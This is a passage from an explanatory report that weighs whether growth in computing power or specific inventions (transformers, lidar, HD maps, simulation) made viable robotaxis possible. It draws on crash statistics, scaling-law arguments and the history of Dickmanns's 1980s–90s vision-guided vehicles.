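# Did computing power alone produce self-driving cars, or were new methods and technologies needed?

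## What a robotaxi has to do and what the two explanations claim

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which a computer steers, accelerates and brakes instead of a human driver. A robotaxi is a self-driving car that carries paying passengers on public roads with no human driver or safety monitor on board. By 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team had a Mercedes sedan ready for a 1,600-kilometre journey on open roads, during which it drove itself 95% of the time, according to Miller's *Seeing Like a Sedan*. Paid rides with nobody at the wheel began only around 2020. By September 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's self-driving project, had covered 271 million miles without a driver, according to *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026).

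Between those dates computers became much faster and cheaper, and engineers also invented many things. According to the compute-only account, applying more computing power to already known methods is enough to explain the progress. According to the enabling-advances account, progress also needed specific inventions, such as new kinds of neural network, laser sensors or detailed maps, that more computing power would not have replaced. Each account has a strong and a weak form, and readers need to know roughly what happens inside the car to tell them apart.

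### An unprotected left turn

At the corner of South Longmore Street and West Southern Avenue in Mesa, Arizona, a flashing yellow arrow lets drivers turn left across a five-lane intersection when there is a gap in oncoming traffic. This is an unprotected left, because no red light stops the oncoming cars. Waymo's *How simulation turns one flashing yellow light into thousands of hours* (2017) uses this corner as its example. A car that turns too soon endangers oncoming drivers, and one that waits too long causes frustration.

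A robotaxi first has to sense its surroundings. A Waymo car carries cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar supplies the three-dimensional geometry of the scene, cameras supply colours and written signs, and radar tracks speed and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust. In Mesa, only the cameras can detect that the arrow is yellow, while the lidar directly measures the distance to an approaching van. A car with only cameras has to estimate that distance from the small difference between two viewpoints or from how the van's image changes between frames.

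The software then has to locate the car. Satellite positioning can be metres out, enough to put the car in the wrong lane, so the software matches the car's lidar readings against an HD map. This is a detailed map, made in advance, that shows lanes, kerbs, signs and signals to within centimetres. The map can replace some computing power, because the on-board computer doesn't have to work out the layout of the intersection on the spot. Waymo says this leaves more real-time processing for whatever is new, such as a temporary stop sign.

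Recognition turns the raw readings into objects, such as a van, two cyclists and a pedestrian at the kerb. In early systems, a programmer chose what to record about each object, for instance a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Waymo's newer software learns in training which properties to record, as Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains.

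The robotaxi must then predict what the van will do. Suppose the van is 100 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour. It will arrive in five seconds if it holds its speed, and the turn may take nearly that long. Whether the gap is usable depends on whether the van's driver will slow down. That may depend in turn on what the robotaxi does, since edging forward is a way to ask the van's driver to yield. Nathaniel Fairfield, who led the behaviour team at Waymo, told Popular Science in *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* that the task is difficult "because understanding people is hard."

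Planning picks a path and a speed for the next few seconds, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands many times a second. Control is the easy part. Robohub (2018) reported that residents of Chandler, Arizona, were complaining about Waymo vans that hesitated too long at an unprotected left turn near the company's offices. The difficulty was working out when it was safe to go. Waymo (2021) later described a planner that had learned different waiting positions for turns at different intersections.

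### Neural networks and how engineers train them

Most of these steps now run on neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. A large network has billions of parameters. Training sets their values. A program feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this millions of times.

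A network architecture is the internal layout of such a network. In a convolutional network, a small grid of parameters slides across the whole image, so a network that has learned to detect a pattern in one corner, such as the edge of a wheel, can detect it anywhere else too. Reusing the parameters greatly reduces the data and arithmetic needed. A convolutional network named AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition contest in 2012, and Miller says accurate detection of cars and pedestrians from camera images became feasible then. A transformer, the architecture used in today's chatbots, cuts its input into pieces and computes, for every pair of pieces, how strongly one should affect the other. The pieces can be words, patches of an image, or the vehicles and lanes around a car. This suits the left turn, where the van's next move may depend on a pedestrian on the far side. It also takes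 a lot of computation, because doubling the number of pieces quadruples the number of pairs.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) calls imitation learning and reinforcement learning the two most prominent approaches for networks that handle the whole driving task. In imitation learning, engineers train the model to copy human driving, which requires recordings collected on real roads. In reinforcement learning, the model learns by trial and error to improve a score, nearly always in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. This requires a good simulator and a lot of computing. If copies of one model drive against each other in the simulator, the method is called self-play.

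Tests are similarly divided into open-loop and closed-loop. An open-loop test compares a model's predicted path with a recording. It takes few resources, but as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out, the model never has to deal with the consequences of its own actions. A closed-loop test lets the model drive, on a road or in a simulator. In a closed-loop test, a car that drifts ten centimetres to the left makes its next decision from a slightly unusual position, drifts a little more, and may end up somewhere no human driver in the training data went.

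More computing can easily lower a model's open-loop error, so it matters how well that error predicts closed-loop driving. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) reported that even the best open-loop measures predicted closed-loop driving only loosely. Newer measures may do better. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found that a score based on collisions, staying on drivable road and making progress ranked models in nearly the same order as a closed-loop benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical order. This result is encouraging but tentative, because it rests on only eight models, all of them recent and strong.

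### Two distinctions the dispute tends to blur

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model in a data centre. On-board compute is the processing speed and memory available inside the car while it drives. A company can multiply its training compute by renting more machines, but the on-board computer has to fit in the car, run on its battery and produce results within a fraction of a second.

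The computing power used for training and the computing power in the car do affect each other. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a vehicle, then training smaller "student" models to imitate them, a technique known as distillation. More training compute can therefore improve a car without changing its onboard computer, within the limits of the smaller model. But "computing power made this possible" might still mean either that a 1990s car lacked a fast enough processor or that nobody in the 1990s could have afforded to train the network, and each claim needs its own evidence.

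The second distinction is between network architecture and system design, which is how sensors, maps, networks, rules and safety checks fit together. Replacing a convolutional network with a transformer changes the architecture, while adding lidar changes the system design, as does adding a separate program that rejects dangerous plans, which Waymo has done.

The oldest choice in system design is between modular and end-to-end systems. A modular system has separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning, as in the left turn described above. Engineers can inspect each part, but the parts may not work well together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that a perception module may score well on detecting objects without helping the planner much. Modular systems also accumulate hand-written rules. *Autonomy 2.0*, an opinion article in the magazine *Communications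 of the ACM*, examined more than 400 reported issues in the planning software of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and found that 47% concerned specific situations the software failed to handle.

An end-to-end model is one trained network that turns sensor input into a planned path or into steering and braking. In an interview that Understanding AI quotes, Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov pointed out that "end-to-end" describes a way of training in which the error signal from the final driving decision flows back through every part, and that the parts can still be distinct. By that standard, Waymo, Tesla and the British start-up Wayve all train end-to-end, although Waymo keeps three large components and the other two companies advertise one.

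So an engineer who credits or dismisses "AI" could be referring to different layers of the system. Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, argued in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that deploying driverless cars safely at scale takes more than better AI. His claim is about system design, and he works for a company whose rivals are selling simpler systems. The claim could be true even if raw computing power explained every improvement in the networks.

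### What counts as a viable robotaxi

Self-driving demonstrations have impressed people for thirty years, so this report needs a stricter definition of success. A viable robotaxi must drive with no human on board to take over, crash no more often than human drivers do, and cost little enough to support a business.

Tesla's Austin service, for example, did not meet the first test when it opened in June 2025 because, as Miller notes, it had safety monitors in the passenger seats.

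For the second test one needs to know how often people crash. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US road-safety regulator, counts 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3.294 trillion miles of driving. About 1.68 million of those crashes injured someone and 36,297 killed someone. Dividing the miles by the crashes gives the typical distance between them:

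| Event on US roads, 2024 | Miles driven per event |
|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | about 530,000 |
| Crash with an injury | about 2 million |
| Fatal crash | about 91 million |

The country recorded 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles that year. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* gives an estimate of 1.10 for 2025, and its *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities in First Half* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026.

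These are very rare events. A car that made one unprotected left turn per mile and crashed on one in every 10,000 would look superb in any demonstration, but it would crash dozens of times as often as people do. Death rates are even harder to measure. If deaths occur at random, a fleet would have to drive about 272 million miles without one to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was below the 2025 human rate. Waymo's total mileage had only just reached that distance in September 2026, so comparisons rely on injuries and airbag deployments, which are more common.

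National averages are also the wrong benchmark for a city taxi. On its safety data page, Waymo puts the human benchmark in its service areas at 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, compared with roughly 0.5 in the national figures. The gap is this wide partly because Waymo's benchmark counts each vehicle in a crash separately, leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and adds an allowance for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to the police. The benchmark also varies by city, from 2.03 in Phoenix to 7.25 in San Francisco. For serious-injury crashes, it is 0.23 per million miles, or one every 4.3 million miles. Waymo has an obvious interest in these numbers, but it calculated them from public records using methods published in peer-reviewed journals, and it acknowledges that no comparison is perfect.

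The cost test is the loosest of the three. Fares have to cover the car, its sensors and computers, and its driving between customers. In California, nearly half of Waymo's miles carry no passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover almost one empty mile too. A method that drives perfectly but needs a computer too expensive for any taxi would fail this test.

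### The two accounts, strong and weak

The strong compute-only account is that the methods of the 1990s, running on today's computers, would be enough for a viable robotaxi. The weak compute-only account is that the field did need new inventions, but cheap computing made them inevitable, because once anyone could afford to train large networks, somebody was bound to find good ways to do it.

According to the strong enabling-advances account, robotaxis would not exist at any realistic level of compute without some named invention. "Realistic" has to mean roughly what a company could buy for its data centre and fit into a taxi, since almost any method might work with unlimited compute. The weak enabling-advances account is that the inventions only made robotaxis arrive sooner.

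A little algebra makes the difference between some of these plainer. Researchers often summarise how a model improves with a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates its error to its compute, data or size. For training compute *C* a common form is

error = *E* + *A* / *C*^α

where *A* and α are constants that describe how fast the error falls, and *E* is the irreducible error, the part that remains however large *C* grows. The strong enabling-advances account amounts to saying that, without the invention, *E* is too high for a safe taxi. The weak one says that *E* was always low enough and the invention merely reduced *A*. Even that can be worth a lot. If α were 0.1, halving *A* would save as much as multiplying training compute by about a thousand, which could easily be a decade or more of waiting. (The errors in published curves are usually open-loop errors, so the step from them to crash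 rates needs its own evidence.)

The labels are slightly misleading, because accounts with opposing labels can agree about whether old methods would have worked. The strong compute-only and weak enabling-advances accounts agree that old methods would eventually have produced self-driving cars, but differ on how much computing that would have taken. The weak compute-only and strong enabling-advances accounts can agree that old methods would have failed, but differ on whether the missing invention was bound to be made.

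The strong compute-only account is the easiest to test, at least in principle, by running a 1990s driving method on modern hardware in closed loop. The account is right if the method approaches human crash rates and wrong if it levels off far short of them. Dickmanns's cars make the account plausible because, according to Miller, computing capacity was their chief bottleneck. But their cameras recorded only black and white, and the software needed several frames to judge the distance of a car that suddenly cut in. A faster processor would have handled those frames sooner, up to the cameras' frame rate, but it could not have added colour.

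Timing is the useful evidence for testing the weak compute-only account. If several groups independently had the same idea soon after the necessary computers became affordable, that would support the account. It would count against the account if an idea went undiscovered or unused for many years while adequate computers were available, or if an invention's progress had some other cause. Lidar may be such an invention. An early automotive unit cost more than $75,000 in 2007, and by 2020 the same maker had units in the $500 range at production volumes. Miller attributes the fall to technological advances and economies of scale. Even with such evidence, the claim that an invention was inevitable is hard to refute, because history happened only once.

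A single counterexample can refute the strong enabling-advances account, provided its defenders name the invention. If they name lidar, one camera-only service that passes all three tests would prove them wrong about lidar, though not about transformers or simulators. If the error curve without the invention flattens out well above the safe level, that would support the strong version, especially if well-funded companies have tried to do without the invention and failed. Under the weak version, the older method should keep improving with compute but lag behind. Evidence that the invention saved hardly any compute would count against the weak version, as would a floor on the older method's error rate that no amount of compute gets below.

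Industry statements tend to support parts of both explanations. *Autonomy 2.0* argues that the older modular systems improved mainly with the number of engineers, and hardly at all with computing power. It credits transformers, new forms of reinforcement learning and learned simulators with making possible systems that do improve with computing power. If that is right, the strong compute-only account is hard to defend, because for years extra computing power would have made little difference. The article leaves open whether cheap computing would have led to those inventions anyway. A slide by Waymo's Vanhoucke, in *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, is similarly ambiguous: "Once you have a good architecture, performance scales with model size and data." Advocates of the compute account could cite the claim about scaling, and advocates of new methods could cite the condition that a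 good architecture comes first.

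## Theoretical arguments about computing power and method

### Moravec's processor thresholds

In the early 1970s Hans Moravec, later a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, tried to make a mainframe computer judge depth from stereo images and found it far too slow for real-time use. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, thought existing computers were already fast enough for human-level intelligence. He believed the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that it needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec (2004) recalls this disagreement in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, and much of the dispute about self-driving cars repeats it.

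Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, set out his side in full. He began with thirty years of computer vision and listed the processor speeds, in millions of instructions per second (MIPS), that particular abilities seemed to need:

| Speed | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or a white spot |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as early self-driving vans did |
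| 100 MIPS | Follow a road, as Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles did on long trips |
| 1,000 MIPS | Gain a coarse three-dimensional sense of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The bottom row is based on programs that took about an hour to do the task at 10 MIPS. That is about 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000-MIPS computer would finish in under four seconds. This is the clearest kind of evidence for the role of computing power, because the method already worked and was useless to a robot only because it was too slow.

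For abilities not in the table, Moravec based his estimates on the human retina. He estimated that it detects edges and motion at a million points about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 100 million MIPS for a whole human mind. On this scale, a 100-MIPS Navlab had about as much computing power as a housefly. He expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS before 2030.

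Moravec also attributed the slow start to the limited computing power available to AI programs. General computing power grew 100,000-fold from 1960 to 1990, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and laboratories bought cheaper machines. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and robots began to drive across the country. On this account, the timing suggests that computing power, rather than ideas, was the bottleneck.

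But the ideas changed in those years too. Moravec notes that programmers hand-crafted the best 1-MIPS programs, while 100-MIPS programs had so many parameters that learning set them better than people could. He treats the switch to learning as a result of faster machines, which puts him closer to the weak compute-only account than to the strong one. He writes that world-champion chess took "a handful of good ideas" as well as a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences searched. His table covers following a road but not other tasks a robotaxi must do, such as predicting whether an oncoming van will yield, and his retina yardstick can't be used to estimate what fraction of a brain that takes.

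### Search, learning and the scaling hypothesis

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that as computing gets cheaper, methods that can use far more of it overtake those that rely on built-in human knowledge. He observes that the computing available to a researcher hardly changes during a single project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge. This always helps in the short term, he says, but progress later reaches a plateau. His examples are the massive search that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, a similar result in the board game Go twenty years later, the victory of statistical methods in speech recognition, and the deep networks that replaced hand-designed feature detectors in computer vision.

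Sutton's essay doesn't mention cars, but its argument is easy to apply to them. Hand-written driving rules are the kind of human knowledge he expects general methods that use more computing power to outperform, and HD maps arguably are too. Lidar is harder to classify because it supplies data rather than a theory of driving.

"The Bitter Lesson" leaves a large role for invention. Sutton argues that more computing helps only through general methods that can use it, and he names two kinds, search and learning. In speech recognition, he writes, the gains came when computing became plentiful "and a means was found to put it to good use." Today's vision networks still have convolution built in. Someone had to invent convolution, self-play and the statistical models that prevailed in speech recognition. An engineer could therefore accept Sutton's whole argument and still believe that robotaxis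 were impossible without transformers.

Driving also differs from Sutton's examples because success has a fixed standard. A robotaxi only has to be viable, whereas a chess program that stops improving will eventually lose to one that doesn't. If a system that relies heavily on maps and rules is already viable when it stops improving, it can carry passengers for years before a more general system overtakes it.

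Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer whom the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calls one of the first people to foresee the scaling of language models, turned the lesson into a forecast in his 2020 essay on the scaling hypothesis. He proposed that once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks on ever more data, and increasingly sophisticated behaviour will emerge without anyone designing it. Vanhoucke put the same condition, an architecture that scales, on his slide. Taken at face value, the hypothesis predicts that new inventions matter much less after some point, but it gives little indication of whether the methods of the 1990s would have been enough.

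### Bias, variance and rare events

The most developed reply from within the industry comes from Mobileye, an Israeli supplier of driver-assistance systems. Amnon Shashua, then the company's chief executive, and Shalev-Shwartz framed the issue in *Autonomous decisions* (2024) as a standard statistical trade-off between two sources of error in a trained model. Bias, or approximation error, occurs when a model can't represent everything that matters. Variance, or generalisation error, occurs when a model fits its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. Restricting a model usually lowers its variance and may raise its bias.

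A compound system, which is a broadly modular design, has some bias because its perception software reduces the scene to a list of road users, lanes and obstacles, and the planner receives no information about anything missing from that list. In return, each part has an easier problem to learn. A single end-to-end network avoids this source of bias but has higher variance, which developers must reduce with huge amounts of data and the computing power to process it. More training compute can't remove the network's bias entirely, because the network still has to fit on the car's computer.

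Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz use an unusual farm vehicle at the roadside to illustrate why end-to-end training needs more data. A network trained to label vehicles learns something from every such vehicle it sees on the shoulder, but a network trained only on the driver's steering and braking gets a useful example only when the vehicle is directly ahead, which happens much less often. Their earlier paper, *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), constructed cases in which the end-to-end approach needs exponentially more examples. These cases prove that such a gap is possible, but not that it occurs in driving.

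Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also calculated how long it would take to fix rare failures one at a time. Suppose a system fails once per million hours, and the target is once per ten million. The failures come from 1,000 different situations, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring in any hour. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, would meet one of these situations a day on average. Engineers must eliminate 900 of them, which Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate would take around three years. That is optimistic even on their own assumptions. The remaining situations turn up less often as others are fixed, so the expected wait is a little over six years. They add that nobody knows how these rare events are really distributed, so the true figure could be better or worse.

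They cite Waymo as evidence that engineered structure can work, and in 2024 they could name no equally safe car that had been developed by collecting data alone. Mobileye sells compound systems, though, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The difference between compound and end-to-end systems was also already smaller than it sounds. They acknowledged that an end-to-end network can have a second output that lists the objects around the car, which gives it much of the benefit of the intermediate step.

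Shashua's emphasis has since changed. A 2023 post he co-wrote, quoted in the forum thread *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*, called the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient." In *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) answered Sutton by name, writing that scaling is necessary but not sufficient and that the bitter lesson "isn't wrong." In their view, the problem is that scaling reduces error too slowly. In language models, error is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of data or parameters raised to a power of 0.1 or less. At a power of 0.1, cutting the error from one in a hundred to one in a million would take 10^40 times as much data or as many parameters.

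That number may be unreliable because the calculation treats a language model's average loss as if it were a failure rate. Average loss, which the published curves describe, measures how badly the model predicts the next word. A model can become much better at a particular task while its average loss falls only slightly.

The explanation they offer for slow scaling is more useful than the number. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, consider a rare situation that makes up a fraction *p* of the training examples. Over *T* training steps, its effects on the network add up in one direction, to about *pT*. Meanwhile the common examples push the same parameters about at random, because ordinary driving often has several right answers and a recording shows only one of them. Random pushes mostly cancel out, so their total grows only as the square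 root of *T*/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions in the input. The network learns the rare situation when the first quantity outgrows the second:

*pT* > √(*T*/*d*), or equivalently *T* > 1/(*d* *p*²)

A situation ten times as rare therefore takes a hundred times as much training data. If the frequency of the *i*-th most common rare situation is proportional to 1/*i*^β (a Zipf distribution), the error falls as *T* to the power −(β − 1)/(2β), where *T* is the amount of training data. With β = 2, the exponent is −1/4. With β = 1.25, which means a heavier tail, it is −1/10, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

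The derivation uses a network with one hidden layer and an artificial dataset, and the value 1.25 is an illustration, not a measurement of traffic. Still, the derivation gives a concrete reason why more of the same data might help very little. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that it doesn't rule out end-to-end learning.

Their remedy is to find the failures first and concentrate training on them. A program called Meteor, built around a vision-language model, examines a driving network's mistakes and describes what may have gone wrong, such as a failure to recognise pedestrians whose legs are hidden behind a car bonnet. It searches millions of hours of recordings for similar scenes, or generates new ones, checks that the network fails on those too, and adds them to the training data. Mobileye also trains its driving policy by self-play, in a simulator that can produce billions of hours of driving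 overnight. Shashua now spends less effort arguing against scale and more on making it effective, but the company has not abandoned compound designs. Mobileye's *Compound AI* still credits its map layer and formal safety rules with reducing variance, and GM's *Compound AI* (2026) recommends a similar mixture.

### When engineers are the bottleneck

Mobileye argues that engineered structure reduces the amount of data a system needs. Two separate groups used the name "Autonomy 2.0" for almost the opposite complaint, that such structure takes too much engineering work. Engineers at Lyft's self-driving unit published a 2021 paper called *Autonomy 2.0: Why is self-driving always 5 years away?* before the magazine article described earlier.

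The Lyft engineers thought the problem lay mainly in planning and simulation. After neural networks succeeded at image recognition, companies used them for perception and then for much of prediction. They kept hand-written rules for most planning because they believed rules would be enough if perception was accurate. This kind of planner scores possible paths with a cost function, a formula in which engineers have set weights for comfort, distance from other vehicles, traffic law and other factors. It then picks the path with the lowest score.

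A faster computer lets this planner compare more paths in the same fraction of a second, but that does not help if the formula has no term for a closed road. Someone has to notice the failure, usually because a safety driver took over, then trace it to a module, write a new term, rebalance the weights and send the car out again. This cycle takes days or weeks, and retuning for a new city can take person-years. If the engineers are right, the price of computing could have fallen tenfold during this period with little effect on how well the cars planned.

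The 2023 version of the magazine article, also titled *Autonomy 2.0*, supports this with figures from California. Between 2018 and 2022, the number of self-driving vehicles in the state rose from 400 to 1,500 and their yearly mileage from two million to five million, while safety drivers still took over more than 2,000 times a year. These totals are weak evidence because they combine companies at very different stages, and because paid driverless rides had already begun elsewhere. A comparison of software is stronger evidence, since Apollo's perception module has ten times as much code as BEVFormer, a transformer that produced state-of-the-art results.

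Both groups want to replace the rules with learned planners and train them in learned simulators. The 2023 article estimates that an hour of testing costs $180 on the road and $2 in simulation, and that a simulated car can cover about a thousand times as many miles in a year. Computing power could then supply some of the driving experience that planners need, which it could not do before. The Lyft engineers thought that capturing rare events would still take hundreds of millions of miles of recorded human driving, and the later magazine version of *Autonomy 2.0* acknowledges that simulators continually need new real data to stay realistic.

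The weak compute-only account doesn't easily explain why planning lagged behind perception in adopting neural networks. Perception switched to them after 2012, but in 2021 the Lyft engineers still described rule-based planning as the industry norm. If cheap computing makes inventions inevitable, nine years is a long delay. A defender could answer that learned planners needed much more computing than learned perception did, or that companies held back for safety reasons. Theory alone won't settle which explanation is right.

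### Dividing the credit

Moravec describes decades in which computers were too slow to make existing ideas work, while the two Autonomy 2.0 groups describe years in which faster computers were available but better ideas were still needed. Both could be right about their own period. That makes it hard to say how much of the overall progress came from computing power, as an example with invented numbers shows.

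Suppose that over some period computing power grows from 1 to 1,000 and the quality of the methods grows from 1 to 10. A car's ability might be the product of the two, or it might equal whichever is smaller, because the smaller one limits what the car can do.

| | Ability if the two multiply | Ability if the scarcer one decides |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| More computing only | 1,000 | 1 |
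| Better methods only | 10 | 1 |
| Both | 10,000 | 10 |

If the gains from computing and methods multiply, logarithms can divide the credit between them. For example, a ten-thousandfold gain is four factors of ten. If computing supplied three of those factors and methods supplied one, computing gets 75% of the credit, regardless of which came first.

If the scarcer of the two factors, computing power or methods, limits performance, neither change achieves anything alone. Whichever comes second appears to produce the entire gain. Averaging over the two possible orders, a technique economists call the Shapley value, gives each factor half the credit. But each would still get half if computing had grown a millionfold instead, so the 50% doesn't measure how much of either was needed. In this model, both were necessary, and at the end, with computing at 1,000 and methods at 10, only better methods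 would help further.

The question "How much of the progress was due to computing?" has a good answer only if the effects of computing power and method roughly multiply together. Whether or not they do, we can still answer "Would the car have worked without this invention?"

### Measured splits in vision and language

Researchers have measured the split between algorithms and compute in fields where results are easier to compare. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a statistical model to published results on ImageNet and used Shapley values to divide the gains. Better algorithms account for 64.9% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet50, a later convolutional network, and compute accounts for 35.1%. For the improvement from AlexNet to ViT-H/14, a large transformer, the shares are 43.7% for algorithms, 44.4% for compute and 11.9% for additional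 data. They judge that algorithms and compute were about equally important overall. They estimate that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months.

How much new algorithms seem to matter, compared with computing power, depends heavily on the performance target. Old methods can reach an easy target with somewhat more computing power, so new algorithms look unimportant. For a very hard target, such as matching human crash rates, an old method might need almost unlimited computing power, so new algorithms appear to explain nearly all the progress. Erdil and Besiroglu found that an earlier estimate of the pace of algorithmic progress could vary about tenfold depending on the target.

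They also cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, who added modern training techniques to a small convolutional network from 1989. Its error rate fell by more than half with no additional data or compute, so some later inventions would have helped in 1989. However, a miniature transformer performed poorly with the same tiny amount of compute and would have looked like a failure at the time.

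Language models show the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues (2024) credited the transformer with about 20% of the algorithmic gains over nine years. They warned that this could be too low if the transformer's main contribution was to make large amounts of compute useful. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that possibility by training small models with and without particular inventions. Most of the changes introduced since 2017, such as new ways of normalising values inside the network, saved a modest and roughly constant share of compute at every scale. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the older design, but the measured improvement from combining them was 7.9-fold.

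The transformer's advantage grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older architecture that processes text one piece at a time. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate that the switch from LSTMs to early transformers is worth a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data, which also helps more at larger scales, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the estimated 3,360-fold improvement on a logarithmic scale.

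In the scaling-law formula, an invention like this raises the exponent α rather than only reducing *A*. This weakens the strong compute-only account, because the old method falls further behind as compute increases. It also supports the weak account because, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, a new architecture may show little advantage on small computers, so researchers may not recognise the advantage until they can afford large ones. The factor of 352 is less certain than the trend, since the largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters and few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs well.

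Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cautions that some of the progress these studies attribute to algorithms may have come from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared language-model recipes and datasets from 2019 with recent ones at small scale. On what they call a naive reading of their result, most of the progress in those years came from the data.

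These percentages don't carry over to driving. The vision and language studies start around 2012, so they don't include the methods of Dickmanns's day. They count training compute but not on-board compute. The ImageNet studies also used existing photographs, so their figures don't measure the effect of adding a lidar, drawing a map or recording another million miles of driving. The studies also measure average performance. Raising a classifier's accuracy from 80% to 90% is great progress on ImageNet, but a robotaxi's safety depends on events that occur once in hundreds of thousands of miles. Researchers have since fitted scaling laws directly to driving models, which removes some of these problems, but those laws still describe average performance.

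## Historical evidence from the first driving machines to 2007

The builders of early self-driving machines usually recorded what computer each one carried, how the machine worked and where it failed. A failure caused by a slow processor supports the compute-only account, at least for its time, but a machine that failed while it had unused processors must have lacked something other than computing power.

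### Ernst Dickmanns and the 4-D method

Dickmanns worked at the German armed forces' university in Munich. His first self-driving road vehicle was VaMoRs, a five-ton van that ran on Intel 8086 microprocessors from 1985. Dickmanns and Graefe (1988) reported that it had reached its top speed of 96 km/h and had several times driven itself along a stretch of more than 20 km in various weather. The first high-speed drives were on empty roads.

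The processors of the day could not analyse whole video images fast enough to steer by them. Dickmanns's group got round this with what he called the 4-D approach (space and time), described in *Vehicles Capable of Dynamic Vision*. The computer keeps a model of the road and of each vehicle nearby, with its position, speed and rough shape. It represents a distant car as only a U, for the two sides and lower edge. The program uses the laws of motion to predict where each object will be when the next image arrives and where its edges should appear in that image. It searches for the edges only there, along short lines at the expected angle, and lengthens the lines when the prediction is uncertain. It uses any mismatch between the predicted and observed edges to correct the model, then repeats the cycle.

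Using predictions to guide image analysis works because little changes between one image and the next. At 25 images a second, a car pulling away at two metres per second gets only eight centimetres farther away between images. Dickmanns estimated that feeding predictions back into the image analysis made it ten to a hundred times as efficient. He wrote that computing power had grown ten-thousandfold over two decades, or tenfold every five years. At that rate, faster chips alone would have taken five to ten years to produce the same gain.

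By 1994 the group had a Mercedes sedan, VaMP, with two cameras facing forward and two facing back. Its 46 image-processing chips, called transputers, followed the lane markings and up to ten other vehicles. Near Paris it drove at up to 130 km/h in three-lane traffic and worked out when it was safe to change lanes, though a human had to approve each change.

The next year the team switched to PowerPC chips, each with about ten times the power of a transputer. They used a fifth as many processors, so the total computing power roughly doubled, and they used it to analyse 25 images a second instead of 12.5. VaMP then drove between Munich and Odense in Denmark, reaching 180 km/h on a free stretch of motorway. According to Dyna-Vision, a website on the group's work, the team made the trip to collect statistics on how well the system performed. The computer drove about 95% of the 1,600 km, and a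 human drove the remaining 80 km or so.

The black-and-white images and the slow judgement of distance caused the main failures that Dickmanns recorded. At construction sites, the software couldn't distinguish yellow lane markings from the white ones beneath them. When a car cut in close ahead, the cameras detected it late because their view was narrow, and the software then took too long to estimate its distance. The 4-D method probably made this delay worse, because it saves computing by searching where objects are predicted to be, and it accepts a new object only after its features have stayed stable over several images.

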